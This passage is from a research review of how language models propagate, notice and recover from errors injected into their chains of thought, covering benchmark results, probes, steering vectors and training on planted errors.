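The five kinds of false statement ranked differently from task to task in how often they propagated. They differed most on MMLU, where a confident assertion of a wrong answer propagated in 31.0% of cases and a contradiction of a factual premise in 8.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same two propagated in 43.8% and 32.4% of cases. On GSM8K, the rates for all five fell between 5% and 8%. Contradictions of a premise propagated least on MMLU but were among the errors that propagated most on GSM8K.

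The size of a numerical error mattered little in this experiment. Jia and Mu added 1 to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added 3, and propagation changed by no more than 4 points on either GSM8K or multistep arithmetic. But Yee and colleagues had found that models recovered more often from large errors. The two results may be compatible, because Yee and colleagues' large errors raised a number by 101, which is absurd in a school problem about apples or buttons, while a doubled number is often plausible.

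Errors also did less damage when the correct value remained in the chain of thought. Across Aravindan and Kejriwal's 13 models, a wrong sum lowered accuracy by an average of 18.0 points. When they kept the correct sum and added that the problem's author thought the result was different, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. Leaving out steps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and adding trivia by 0.4, though Ministral 3B lost 15 points when steps were missing.

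An injected falsehood can cause a wrong answer even if the model doesn't use it in the calculation. In one of these problems, a person does 30 squats and adds 5 each day, and the solution correctly reaches 45. Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted the claim that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B then reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grows by 5, and answered 60 without using the 4. Searching the continuation for the planted number would miss this case.

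The unit conversions are a special case, because the converted value is usually correct. One problem asks how many minutes it takes to wash some windows, and the altered solution gives 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600, which is wrong only because the question asked for minutes. Other questions don't name a unit, as Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, so some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable. An earlier version of the paper reported losses of 20–30% from these conversions even for the largest models. In the revised results, the largest models lose between 1 and 8 points, and the average loss across all 13 models is 8.6 points.

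### Early and late errors

Early errors did more harm than late ones in both studies that varied where in a single chain they injected the error. Von Recum and colleagues found this across their reasoning models. In Jia and Mu's results for Gemma, errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when injected a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% three quarters of the way through.

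An early error has more later steps to affect. Of the errors Jia and Mu injected, 19.7% propagated when one or two steps remained, and 41.0% did when nine or more remained. The number of remaining steps can't fully explain the effect of position, though, because among chains with three or four steps left, errors in the middle spread less than those at either end. Jia and Mu attribute the high rate for late errors to hard problems with long chains, where several steps remain even after an error three quarters of the way through.

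The models that von Recum and colleagues found robust had more trouble with early injections than the headline result suggests. In a follow-up on the logic problems, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each injection. This raised average majority robustness by 20.5 points when the injection was an unrelated chain of thought placed a tenth of the way through, so the average without "Wait" was at most 79.5%. The gain was 0.9 points for a wrong step at the same position.

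### Text that opens the reasoning

The most damaging place for an injection seems to be the very beginning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started the model's thinking with text that it had not written and let it continue. Their main tests used five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and programming. They tried four kinds of opening:

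- vague remarks with no information about the problem
- a chain of thought about an unrelated question
- a chain about a slightly altered version of the question
- a chain about the right question that ends in a wrong answer

Before injecting these texts, Yang and colleagues showed them to the models and asked whether they were useful. The larger models recognized the unrelated chains almost perfectly. They were much worse at recognizing chains with a wrong answer, and were better at solving the questions than at spotting these chains.

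When the same texts were placed at the start of the models' own thinking, accuracy fell for all four kinds. It had been above 70% for every model, and in the worst case it lost 92% of its original value. A model could therefore recognize a chain as irrelevant when asked and still follow it when it appeared as its own reasoning. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model where the inserted text was the first tenth of an unrelated chain. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated subject. Adding an instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

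Larger models were less accurate after these short unrelated openings. The smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, followed a similar pattern. The effect weakened with longer excerpts, and all sizes did about equally badly with complete unrelated chains. These results are compatible with the finding that larger models recover better from wrong sums, because an unrelated opening contains no faulty step to check. To recover, the model has to return to a question it has not yet begun to discuss.

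*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* offers evidence for this explanation. It inserted distracting reasoning at different points in a chain, and the results suggested that models rely on the restatement of the question that usually begins a chain. It then repeated the test with that first paragraph left in place. Average recovery exceeded 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which improved but stayed below 60%. The paragraph adds no information, since the question is already in the context, but it evidently helps models recover.

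### Why results for the same model differ

Both von Recum et al. and Yang et al. tested EXAONE-Deep-32B and the R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models nearly always recovered from injected errors in one study and often failed to in the other, so differences in the models' training can't explain the conflicting results.

The choice of problems probably accounts for part of it. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, including the weakest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Yang and colleagues used that same model to produce their incorrect chains, so they could include a question in that test only if the model had got it wrong at least once in five attempts.

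The studies also differ in how much text they inject. Von Recum and colleagues inject a wrong continuation one step long, while the other study injects an incorrect chain that runs to a final answer, so the model only has to stop thinking and report it. Garcia's experiments with finished solutions showed that smaller models readily copy a closing line. Von Recum and colleagues also made their earliest injection a tenth of the way through the chain, when the model had usually restated the question already.

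Von Recum and colleagues consider the other design less realistic because it doesn't use the model's own chain. But swapping models in their experiment changed the scores by at most three points, which suggests that text the model didn't write is not much of a handicap in itself. The missing start and the ready-made wrong answer seem to matter more.

Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also seem to conflict. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell by 35 points after a wrong sum in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, while Jia and Mu found that errors propagated in only 12.4% of cases. Jia and Mu altered the model's own solutions to problems it had solved, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied solutions from the dataset. The edits also differed. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, a girl buys 3 apples and the altered step says 7, so the correct number is still in the question. Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the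 result of a calculation, which the model can correct only by redoing it. Yee and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 recovered more often from copying errors than from calculation errors.

Training is a more likely explanation when the models differ. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, still answered correctly in 95.0% of continuations after a wrong step. But these were logic problems that had passed von Recum and colleagues' strict filter. A fair comparison would give both versions of Llama the same problems and errors.

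### Models released in 2026

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely edit the thinking of the strongest models. Yang and colleagues left out OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this reason. Researchers testing recent closed models therefore tend to put the error in the model's input instead.

In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 (released in July 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash (released in August) and GPT-5.6. They turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, where later turns depend on earlier results. They ran each task once as written and once with a flaw in the input to one turn, and repeated every run three times.

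Flaws in the reasoning lowered the success rate the most, by 51 points on average, ranging from 43 points for Claude Opus 5 to 60 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These flaws included a statement that contradicted earlier results, a causal claim based only on a correlation, and a suggestion to use an unsuitable method. Pressure toward an unjustified conclusion lowered the success rate by 32 points on average, flawed evidence by 22, and changes to the wording, units or conditions of the problem by 9.

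These losses are much larger than those of the open-weight reasoning models, but the two are not directly comparable. Lyu and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the answer was right and the reasoning valid. Claude Opus 5 and human annotators both judged this, and any disagreement between them counted as a failure. A model that reached the right answer after repeating a planted false statement could therefore fail. The flaws were also in the task itself, which a model has more reason to trust than a stray step in its own chain. And if someone has altered the only copy of a measurement, a model cannot recover the original by checking.

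Many injected errors had no visible effect at first. In 58% of the failures caused by altered data, and 74% of those caused by false citations, the first sign of trouble came at least two turns after the error. Once an effect lasted beyond the turn in which it appeared, the model recovered in only 17.1% of cases. Models kept working through the task despite the errors. Altered data lowered the success rate by 34 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model, but the share of turns that moved the task forward fell by less than 4 points.

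Late errors did more harm than early ones, the opposite of the pattern within a single chain. A suggestion to use an unsuitable method caused a loss of 30.6 points when it came early in the task and 37.3 when it came late, and changes of terminology and units also did more harm late. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late flaw leaves fewer turns to notice and correct it. An early error can spoil more later steps, but it also gives the model more chances to repair it, and which effect is stronger may depend on the task.

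More accurate models were not always more robust. When the injected error was a false scientific premise, GPT-5.6's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 65.4%, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 89.1% to 72.2%. GPT-5.5, the older OpenAI model, also scored higher than GPT-5.6 with the false premise, at 73.5%.

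## How models recover

A right answer after an injected error doesn't show how the model recovered. The text the model writes after the error is the easiest evidence to collect, but many recoveries leave no sign in it, so researchers also change the text available to the model and examine its internal state.

### Written doubt

Reasoning models often respond to an injection with a phrase such as "Wait, no". To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an injection pointed to an error or irrelevant material in the earlier reasoning. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences did so. The share jumped right after an injection and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. It rose most after false or irrelevant text and least after a correct step from another model.

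The classifier matched the majority view of four annotators on 93.7% of 400 test sentences. That test was fairly easy, because half the sentences were variations on ten examples of doubt. In the real chains, two of the ten largest groups of sentences that it marked as expressing doubt contain ordinary mathematics, such as "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m". The classifier therefore probably overcounts doubt, but it would do so in undisturbed chains too, so this is unlikely to explain the jump.

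An expression of doubt doesn't mean the model has found an error. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued from another model's correct step, it wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", tested the step on the number 23 and carried on. When it continued from the opening of an unrelated chain about bias in machine learning, it gave an example on that subject before writing that it had gone off track. Doubt was slightly more common in chains that ended correctly, but this is weak evidence that it helps, since a better model might both express more doubt and solve more problems.

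The paraphrasing test gives some evidence about whether expressing doubt leads models to correct themselves. Rewording a chain cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to 6.8%, and the share stayed low, at 7.6%, in the text the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models wrote chains 22% to 62% shorter than before, and in mathematics accuracy fell more consistently than after any other injection. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models had lost a signal that prompts them to correct themselves. But rewording changes much more than the amount of doubt, and some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases in each subject with their originals and judged that 7% in mathematics and 8% in logic were not equivalent.

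### Adding doubt

Von Recum and colleagues tested the effect of doubt more directly in a follow-up on the logic problems, where they added "Wait" after each injection. The table shows the average change in majority robustness, in percentage points, for injections at three positions in the chain.

| Injection | A tenth of the way | Halfway | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chain of thought | +20.5 | +8.0 | +6.7 |
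| Wikipedia text | +3.2 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Paraphrase | +3.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Random characters | +2.2 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Invented fact | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Wrong continuation | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Correct step by another model | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the model, the problem and the altered prefix are the same with and without the extra word, so differences in ability or difficulty can't produce the gain. Most of the benefit came after unrelated chains, where the model has to return to the question. The gain was under one point after a wrong step, partly because most models already recovered from nearly all of those. Averaged across the seven injections, early "Wait"s gained 10.9 points for EXAONE-Deep-32B, which had trouble with unrelated chains, and 0.3 for QwQ-32B. The gain after early paraphrases suggests that missing doubt caused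 part of the loss from those paraphrases. But the researchers didn't try a neutral word in place of "Wait", so any interruption might have had some of the same effect.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* provides a better-controlled comparison and uses the models' own mistakes. Four non-reasoning models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in 2,017 chains. The models' average confidence at that step was still between 95% and 99.9%.

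In the next stage, each model continued from its wrong step with the stated confidence set to either 95% or 10%. Only the number changed, so any difference in the results must come from the stated confidence. A third version kept the original confidence and added a sentence saying the step contained an error. The same test on correct steps measured the harm from false alarms. The table shows the share of continuations that ended in the right answer.

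| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, error pointed out | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

All four models repaired more errors when the text expressed doubt, so their failure to express it themselves was part of the problem. The gain for Phi-4 is uncertain because it rests on only 25 chains. Doubt also led the models to abandon correct work. If a fraction π of the doubted steps are really wrong, doubt helps overall only when

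π > loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

For Llama, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss 13.0, so at least 56% of the doubted steps must be wrong for the gains to offset the losses. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. A model that doubted every step equally would usually fall below these thresholds, because most steps in a typical chain are correct.

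### Finding an error and repairing one

A model can repair an error without being able to locate it. Von Recum and colleagues used BIG-Bench Mistake to test whether models could find the first wrong step. The table shows their results on three of its five tasks, which involve completing bracket sequences, ordering objects, and tracking objects as people swap them. The last column repeats the share of right answers after one injected wrong step, from their separate test on logic problems.

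| Model | Finds error: brackets | Finds error: ordering | Finds error: swaps | Right after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.4% | 7.3% | 51.6% | 63.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10.3% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 18.5% | 5.2% | 67.7% | 96.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.4% | 31.4% | 86.3% | 98.9% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 52.3% | 54.3% | 94.5% | 99.8% |
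| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 66.9% | 94.6% | 99.8% |

The logic problems include the same three kinds of task, but models are much better at repairing an error than at finding one. Llama-Nemotron-8B found the error in 5.2% of the ordering solutions but answered 96.8% of the logic problems correctly after a wrong step. Part of the gap comes from the tests, because the logic problems were limited to ones that every model could solve, while BIG-Bench Mistake had no such filter. It also gives no credit to a model that notices a mistake but names the wrong step. Repair is also easier, because a model can work out the result again without comparing it with the faulty version.

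The larger models that Yang and colleagues tested followed unrelated chains that they could recognize as unrelated when asked. A model that scores well at finding errors on request may therefore still fail to recover from them while reasoning. Even OpenAI's o3, the best model on most of the five tasks, found only 64.3% of the errors in word-sorting solutions.

### Recovery without a written correction

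Some recoveries happen after the thinking has ended. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with one arithmetic error, placed it at the start of a model's thinking, and let the model continue. They checked the conclusion of the thinking separately from the final answer the model gave afterwards. They tested Qwen3-4B and three R1-Distill models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

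In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the 32-billion-parameter model concluded in its thinking that she earns $20. In its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7, which left 9 eggs and the correct total of $18. This is a silent recovery because the model never acknowledged the error, even though it wrote out the correct sum. These models write a short worked solution after their thinking, which gives them a second attempt at the problem.

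On GSM8K, the three R1-Distill models recovered this way in 55% to 77% of cases and reached the right result within the thinking in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH500, they recovered this way in 41% to 58% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error while thinking more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. The R1-Distill models' low rate of correction while thinking is surprising, given how often they expressed doubt in von Recum and colleagues' tests. GPT-5's openings contained no doubts, and the models may have continued in that style, as they did after paraphrases.

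Silent recovery was much rarer without an injection. The 8-billion-parameter model followed wrong thinking with a right answer on 1.9% of GSM8K problems, and the figure was 0.5% or less in every other case. These figures understate the recovery rate because they are shares of all problems, and the thinking was usually right. When the thinking was wrong on GSM8K, the models recovered roughly 5% to 11% of the time, still far below the rate for injected errors. Phan and colleagues take the difference to mean that natural errors don't trigger the mechanism behind the recoveries. Natural errors may also occur mostly on problems that are hard for the model, which it is likely to get wrong again in the answer.

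Phan and colleagues varied the test to rule out simpler explanations. The table shows the share of GSM8K cases in which the thinking was wrong but the answer was right.

| Version of the test | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard injection | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| New problems, never published | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
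| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

GPT-5 created the new problems by changing the names, numbers and setting of GSM8K questions. The models can't have memorized the answers, and they recovered at similar or higher rates. In the hidden-question version, the model had only the altered chain when it wrote its answer, so it could not have restarted from the question. Recovery fell in all four models but remained common in the larger ones.

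However, the numbers are still in the chain when the question is hidden. The chain about the eggs includes the 3 that the woman eats and the 4 more that she uses, so the model can add them again. The test shows that the models took numbers from the chain, but not that they detected the wrong sum.

Jia and Mu interpret similar behavior very differently, as "silent bypass", in which the model reaches the answer without relying on the altered step. Under their main labels, silent bypass accounts for 94.5% of Gemma-2-9B-IT's continuations on GSM8K. The text alone can leave it unclear whether a model relied on the step. In one example, the altered step gave not(True) as True, and Gemma then wrote "not(True) and False = False and False", using the correct value without comment. Their automatic judge, under its main instructions, and their human annotators classified this case differently.

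To separate recoveries with visible support from those without it, Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters in the text before an error, so that the chain looked careless. All three of their models recovered more often. In GPT-4, recoveries with visible support became more common and those without it less common, while the reverse happened in Claude 3 Opus. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have distinct mechanisms. The results also fit a simpler account, in which a model first recovers and then does or doesn't explain the recovery. If GPT-4 explains more of its recoveries, the unexplained share can fall without any change in how it recovers.

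### Reading the internal state

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether a chain of thought will end in a wrong answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to give a score.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong chain gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong chains score 0.9 and 0.6, and two right ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the wrong chain scores higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

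Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained such a probe on 100 problems from MATH-500 and tested it on 200 others. The chains had no injected errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, while the model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong and right chains (4.55 and 4.87 out of 5). For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model tested, the AUROC was 0.85. On 89 chains from Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that used only the first step reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step.

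Yuan and colleagues describe this as hidden awareness of errors, but a probe could also do well by detecting that a problem is hard. To check, they sampled several solutions to the same problems and compared the wrong ones with the right ones. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong solutions got higher error scores, averaging 0.48 against 0.28 for its right ones. For the reasoning model, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, but the difference was not significant. Only 14 problems had both kinds of solution, so the probe may still detect errors in that model, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is detecting errors or difficulty. The comparison with text also favors the probe, because the text classifier only counted words, and a capable model reading the same step might find more signs of an error.

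Jia and Mu's results show how much a probe's accuracy depends on its labels. With labels from their keyword rule, a probe distinguished bypass, correction and propagation with 99.9% accuracy. When a language model relabeled the same cases, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The first probe had mostly learned which kind of error the researchers had planted. Their probe for error propagation alone reached 86.2%, and it is based on the more reliable distinction between right and wrong answers.

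Phan and colleagues trained probes to separate correct answers that followed an injected error from correct answers that followed correct thinking. The AUROC was at least 0.998 on GSM8K. This result alone doesn't show that the model recognizes errors, because altered text leaves traces in the activations whether or not it does. Von Recum and colleagues could detect paraphrases with 99.6% accuracy, although most had the same meaning as the original. Their probes for the various injections also became much more accurate right after the first attention layer, which seems too early for the model to have checked any mathematics.

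To address this, Phan and colleagues applied their probe to cases where the model had not recovered. It classed 64% to 68% of these failures as recoveries, compared with nearly all the real recoveries. A probe that responded only to recovery would class almost no failures that way, so a rate near zero is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, which they use. Their probe evidently responds to the altered text as well. A new probe, trained to distinguish recoveries from failures after the same kind of error, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K, which is better evidence of a difference inside the model. But the activations came from the final answer, where the model was already writing correct or incorrect working, so the new probe may detect the result of a recovery and not its cause.

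### Changing the internal state

Steering can test for a cause. Researchers add a chosen list of numbers, or vector, to the activations while the model generates text, and see whether its behavior changes. Phan and colleagues built what they call a critique vector from 1,000 GSM8K training questions. For each question q, they averaged the activations over the final answer in two runs, one with an injected error and one without, where both had reached the right answer. The vector is the average difference:

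v = average over q of [h(q, with error) − h(q, without error)]

During generation, they added a vector v, scaled by α, to the activations in one layer. A positive α should make the model behave more as it does when it recovers, and a negative α less. When they translated the vector into the words it makes more likely, the top words included "Wait" and "however" for the 32-billion-parameter model and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

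With α = 1, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with an injected error rose from 77% to nearly 90%. With α = −1, it fell to just over 50%. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which tests error-finding, a positive α raised accuracy by 1.3 to 7.3 points, depending on the model, and a negative α lowered it by 1.7 to 5.1. Adding the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had small effects in no consistent direction, so the vector's effect depends on more than evoking the idea of error.

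The benefit on ordinary problems is doubtful. Most changes were small, and the 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell slightly with positive steering, from 71.3% to 70.3%. The unsteered Qwen3-4B scored 57.7% in this comparison but about 96% on the same benchmark elsewhere in the paper, and Phan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Jia and Mu had much less success with Gemma. They took the direction their probe used to predict error propagation and added it at various strengths. None of the 726 continuations from bypass cases became wrong. Propagating cases stayed wrong about 94% of the time, and random directions did no better. When they combined eight directions at the highest strength, 14 of 57 propagating cases (24.6%) changed.

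These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in nearly every respect. Gemma-2-9B-IT isn't a reasoning model, so steering may have less self-correction to strengthen. Jia and Mu derived their direction from activations around the planted step, while Phan and colleagues derived theirs from the final answer and chose the layer where steering had the largest effect on training problems. A direction can also predict an outcome well without being one the model uses to produce it.

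Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after four attempts to repair errors with their probe:

- Removing the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 points and, at the highest strength, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 6.
- Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions gave Qwen2.5-3B 62% accuracy, against 56% for a random choice, although at least one solution was right for 88% of problems.
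- Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking only when the answer was actually wrong raised it by 1.
- Replacing activations from a wrong solution with those from a right one lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two lowered it to zero.

The paper describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal". The revision test is the most informative, because even perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong hardly helped. Models did better in the experiments with stated confidence, where the text identified the faulty step and all the problems were ones they could sometimes solve. The activation swap is weak evidence because it damaged the model's ability to write coherent text. The four failures show that this probe is a poor tool for repair, but they leave open whether the model itself uses the same information.

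### Detecting the error or redoing the work

When a model silently recovers from an error in simple arithmetic, the best explanation is that it redoes the calculation. This fits the hidden-question test, where the models used the numbers in the chain but not the planted sum. It also fits the contrast with natural errors. A model that can easily add 3 and 4 will get 7 on a second attempt, regardless of who wrote 6 the first time, but a model that has misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand it again. A general ability to detect errors should have helped more with the natural ones.

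Recalculation doesn't fully explain recovery. If it did, a vector associated with "Wait" and "Nope" would be unlikely to raise or lower Qwen3-4B's recovery rate so much. Perhaps the model also detects a conflict between the old result and the new one, which makes it more likely to keep the new one. In that case, it disregards the planted result while it recalculates and detects the disagreement afterwards.

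The existing experiments can't establish the order of these events, because the critique vector comes from answers that already contain the correct working. A more direct test would be to look for the signal immediately after the wrong sum, before the model has written anything else, and then remove it. If the model still recovered as often, recalculation would be enough to explain the recovery.

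## Training models to correct their own mistakes

Phan and colleagues found that their models recovered far less often from natural errors than from injected ones, so a model that can correct injected errors may still fail to correct its own. Training therefore has to address the model's own errors, which are harder to collect than injected ones.

### How natural errors begin and grow

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the errors that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B made on AMC and AIME competition problems. They split each chain of thought into steps at blank lines, had Gemini 3 Pro label the steps, and had people check the labels. They counted a step as invalid if it introduced an error that kept the model from reaching the right answer.

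More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the failed chains contained exactly one invalid step. The model kept writing steps that followed plausibly from the invalid one, so failed chains were much longer than successful ones. This extra length makes the errors seem earlier than they are. An error at step 20 of a solution that normally takes 40 steps is halfway through, but if the model continues to step 100, the same error falls in the first fifth of the chain.

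The model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply at the step where the error began. Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from the last valid step. In more than 20% of the failed chains, at least one continuation reached the right answer. These continuations start before the error, so this result shows how often the model could have avoided the error, not how often it could recover from it. In the other failed chains, no sampled continuation succeeded even with the error removed, so the problem was probably too hard for this small model.

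*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) includes prefixes that extend past the error. It cut failed Qwen3-4B chains on AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples it presents, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then fell sharply, and the model seldom recovered from later cuts.

### The same error in a user's message

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the model's own response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. The main test covered 14 open-weight non-reasoning models. The errors appeared in answers to trivial questions such as 1 + 1, in GSM8K solutions where GPT-4.1 had written the errors,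 and in solutions from the PRM800K dataset, where other language models had made them. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

| Problems | Error in own response | Error in user's message | Own response, "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

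1 − (accuracy after an error in its own response) / (accuracy after the same error in a user's message)

The GSM8K averages give 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Across all models and problem sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

The models could evidently fix most of these errors. But an error in the user's message also comes with a new turn, which invites the model to solve the problem again, while an answer in the model's own response may look finished. In one of Tsui's examples, the response already reads "The answer is 3", and the model stops there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of the new turn.

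Showing models their errors in a user's message led them to correct most planted errors but few natural ones. Tsui took errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors this way. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and some of these successes may be luck, since a model that fails a problem once can solve it on a second try. Lack of ability probably explains most of the remaining failures.

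Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The median example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two large collections of reasoning-model output are 30 and 170, partly because those examples are longer.

Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short examples of reasoning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. The blind spot shrank by 76% on average, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. On GSM8K, accuracy after an error in the model's own response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. However, accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also lowers the measured blind spot. Measured against the original 65.2%, the remaining GSM8K blind spot would be 44% instead of the reported 35%.

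### Supervised training on planted errors

The easiest way to produce training data is to insert errors into correct solutions, followed by corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In 80% of the training chains, every step was correct. In the rest, a program chose one to four correct steps and inserted a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before each.

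Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text. Wu and colleagues masked the wrong steps, which means they left them out of the loss. If s′ is the wrong step, a the admission of a mistake and s the correct step, each planted error adds only these terms:

−log p(a | question, earlier steps, s′) − log p(s | question, earlier steps, s′, a)

No term rewards the model for writing s′ itself, but s′ remains in the input, so the model can learn what an error looks like.

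The researchers compared these models with versions trained only on correct chains. Across 1,000 problems, training on errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma gained nothing.

Wu and colleagues then cut chains right after their first wrong step and checked whether the model flagged the mistake in its next step. Some errors were planted, and the rest were natural errors made by the versions trained on correct chains.

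| Model and task | Recognized planted errors | Recognized natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

In multiplication, Qwen still recognized most natural errors but often failed to fix them. It corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted errors. Wu and colleagues report that when models recognized an error but failed to fix it, they almost always wrote the same wrong step again, yet also that such repeats made up 25% of Qwen's failures to correct natural multiplication errors. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because Qwen had recognized more than half of the errors it failed to correct.

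The planting method could produce almost all the errors that the models made naturally. For 100 natural multiplication errors from each model, the researchers generated 10,000 planted errors at the same step, and the exact natural error appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases. Planted and natural errors probably differ in where they fall. A program plants errors at random, mostly in steps that the model would get right. Natural errors occur where the model's own calculation is wrong, and that calculation is likely to give the same result again. Wu and colleagues' finding that more random sampling hardly improved correction supports this explanation.

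The scoring was strict because it counted only immediate corrections, although one of the paper's examples shows a repair near the end of the chain. All three models were very small. Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not try reinforcement learning on these tasks.

### Why similar data worked from scratch

A year earlier, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got much better results with planted errors. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems with very simple arithmetic. The usual mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before the quantities it depends on are known. To make what they call retry data, Ye and colleagues used a program that inserts the start of such a step at each point with a fixed probability, then adds a marker that withdraws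 it.

On problems with 23 operations, more than any in training, models trained on error-free data scored about 78%. Models trained with a retry probability of 50% scored about 94%, even though they saw fewer problems because both kinds of model trained on the same amount of text. Masking the errors made little difference. The models also did not pick up the habit of making mistakes. With a retry probability of 20%, they withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

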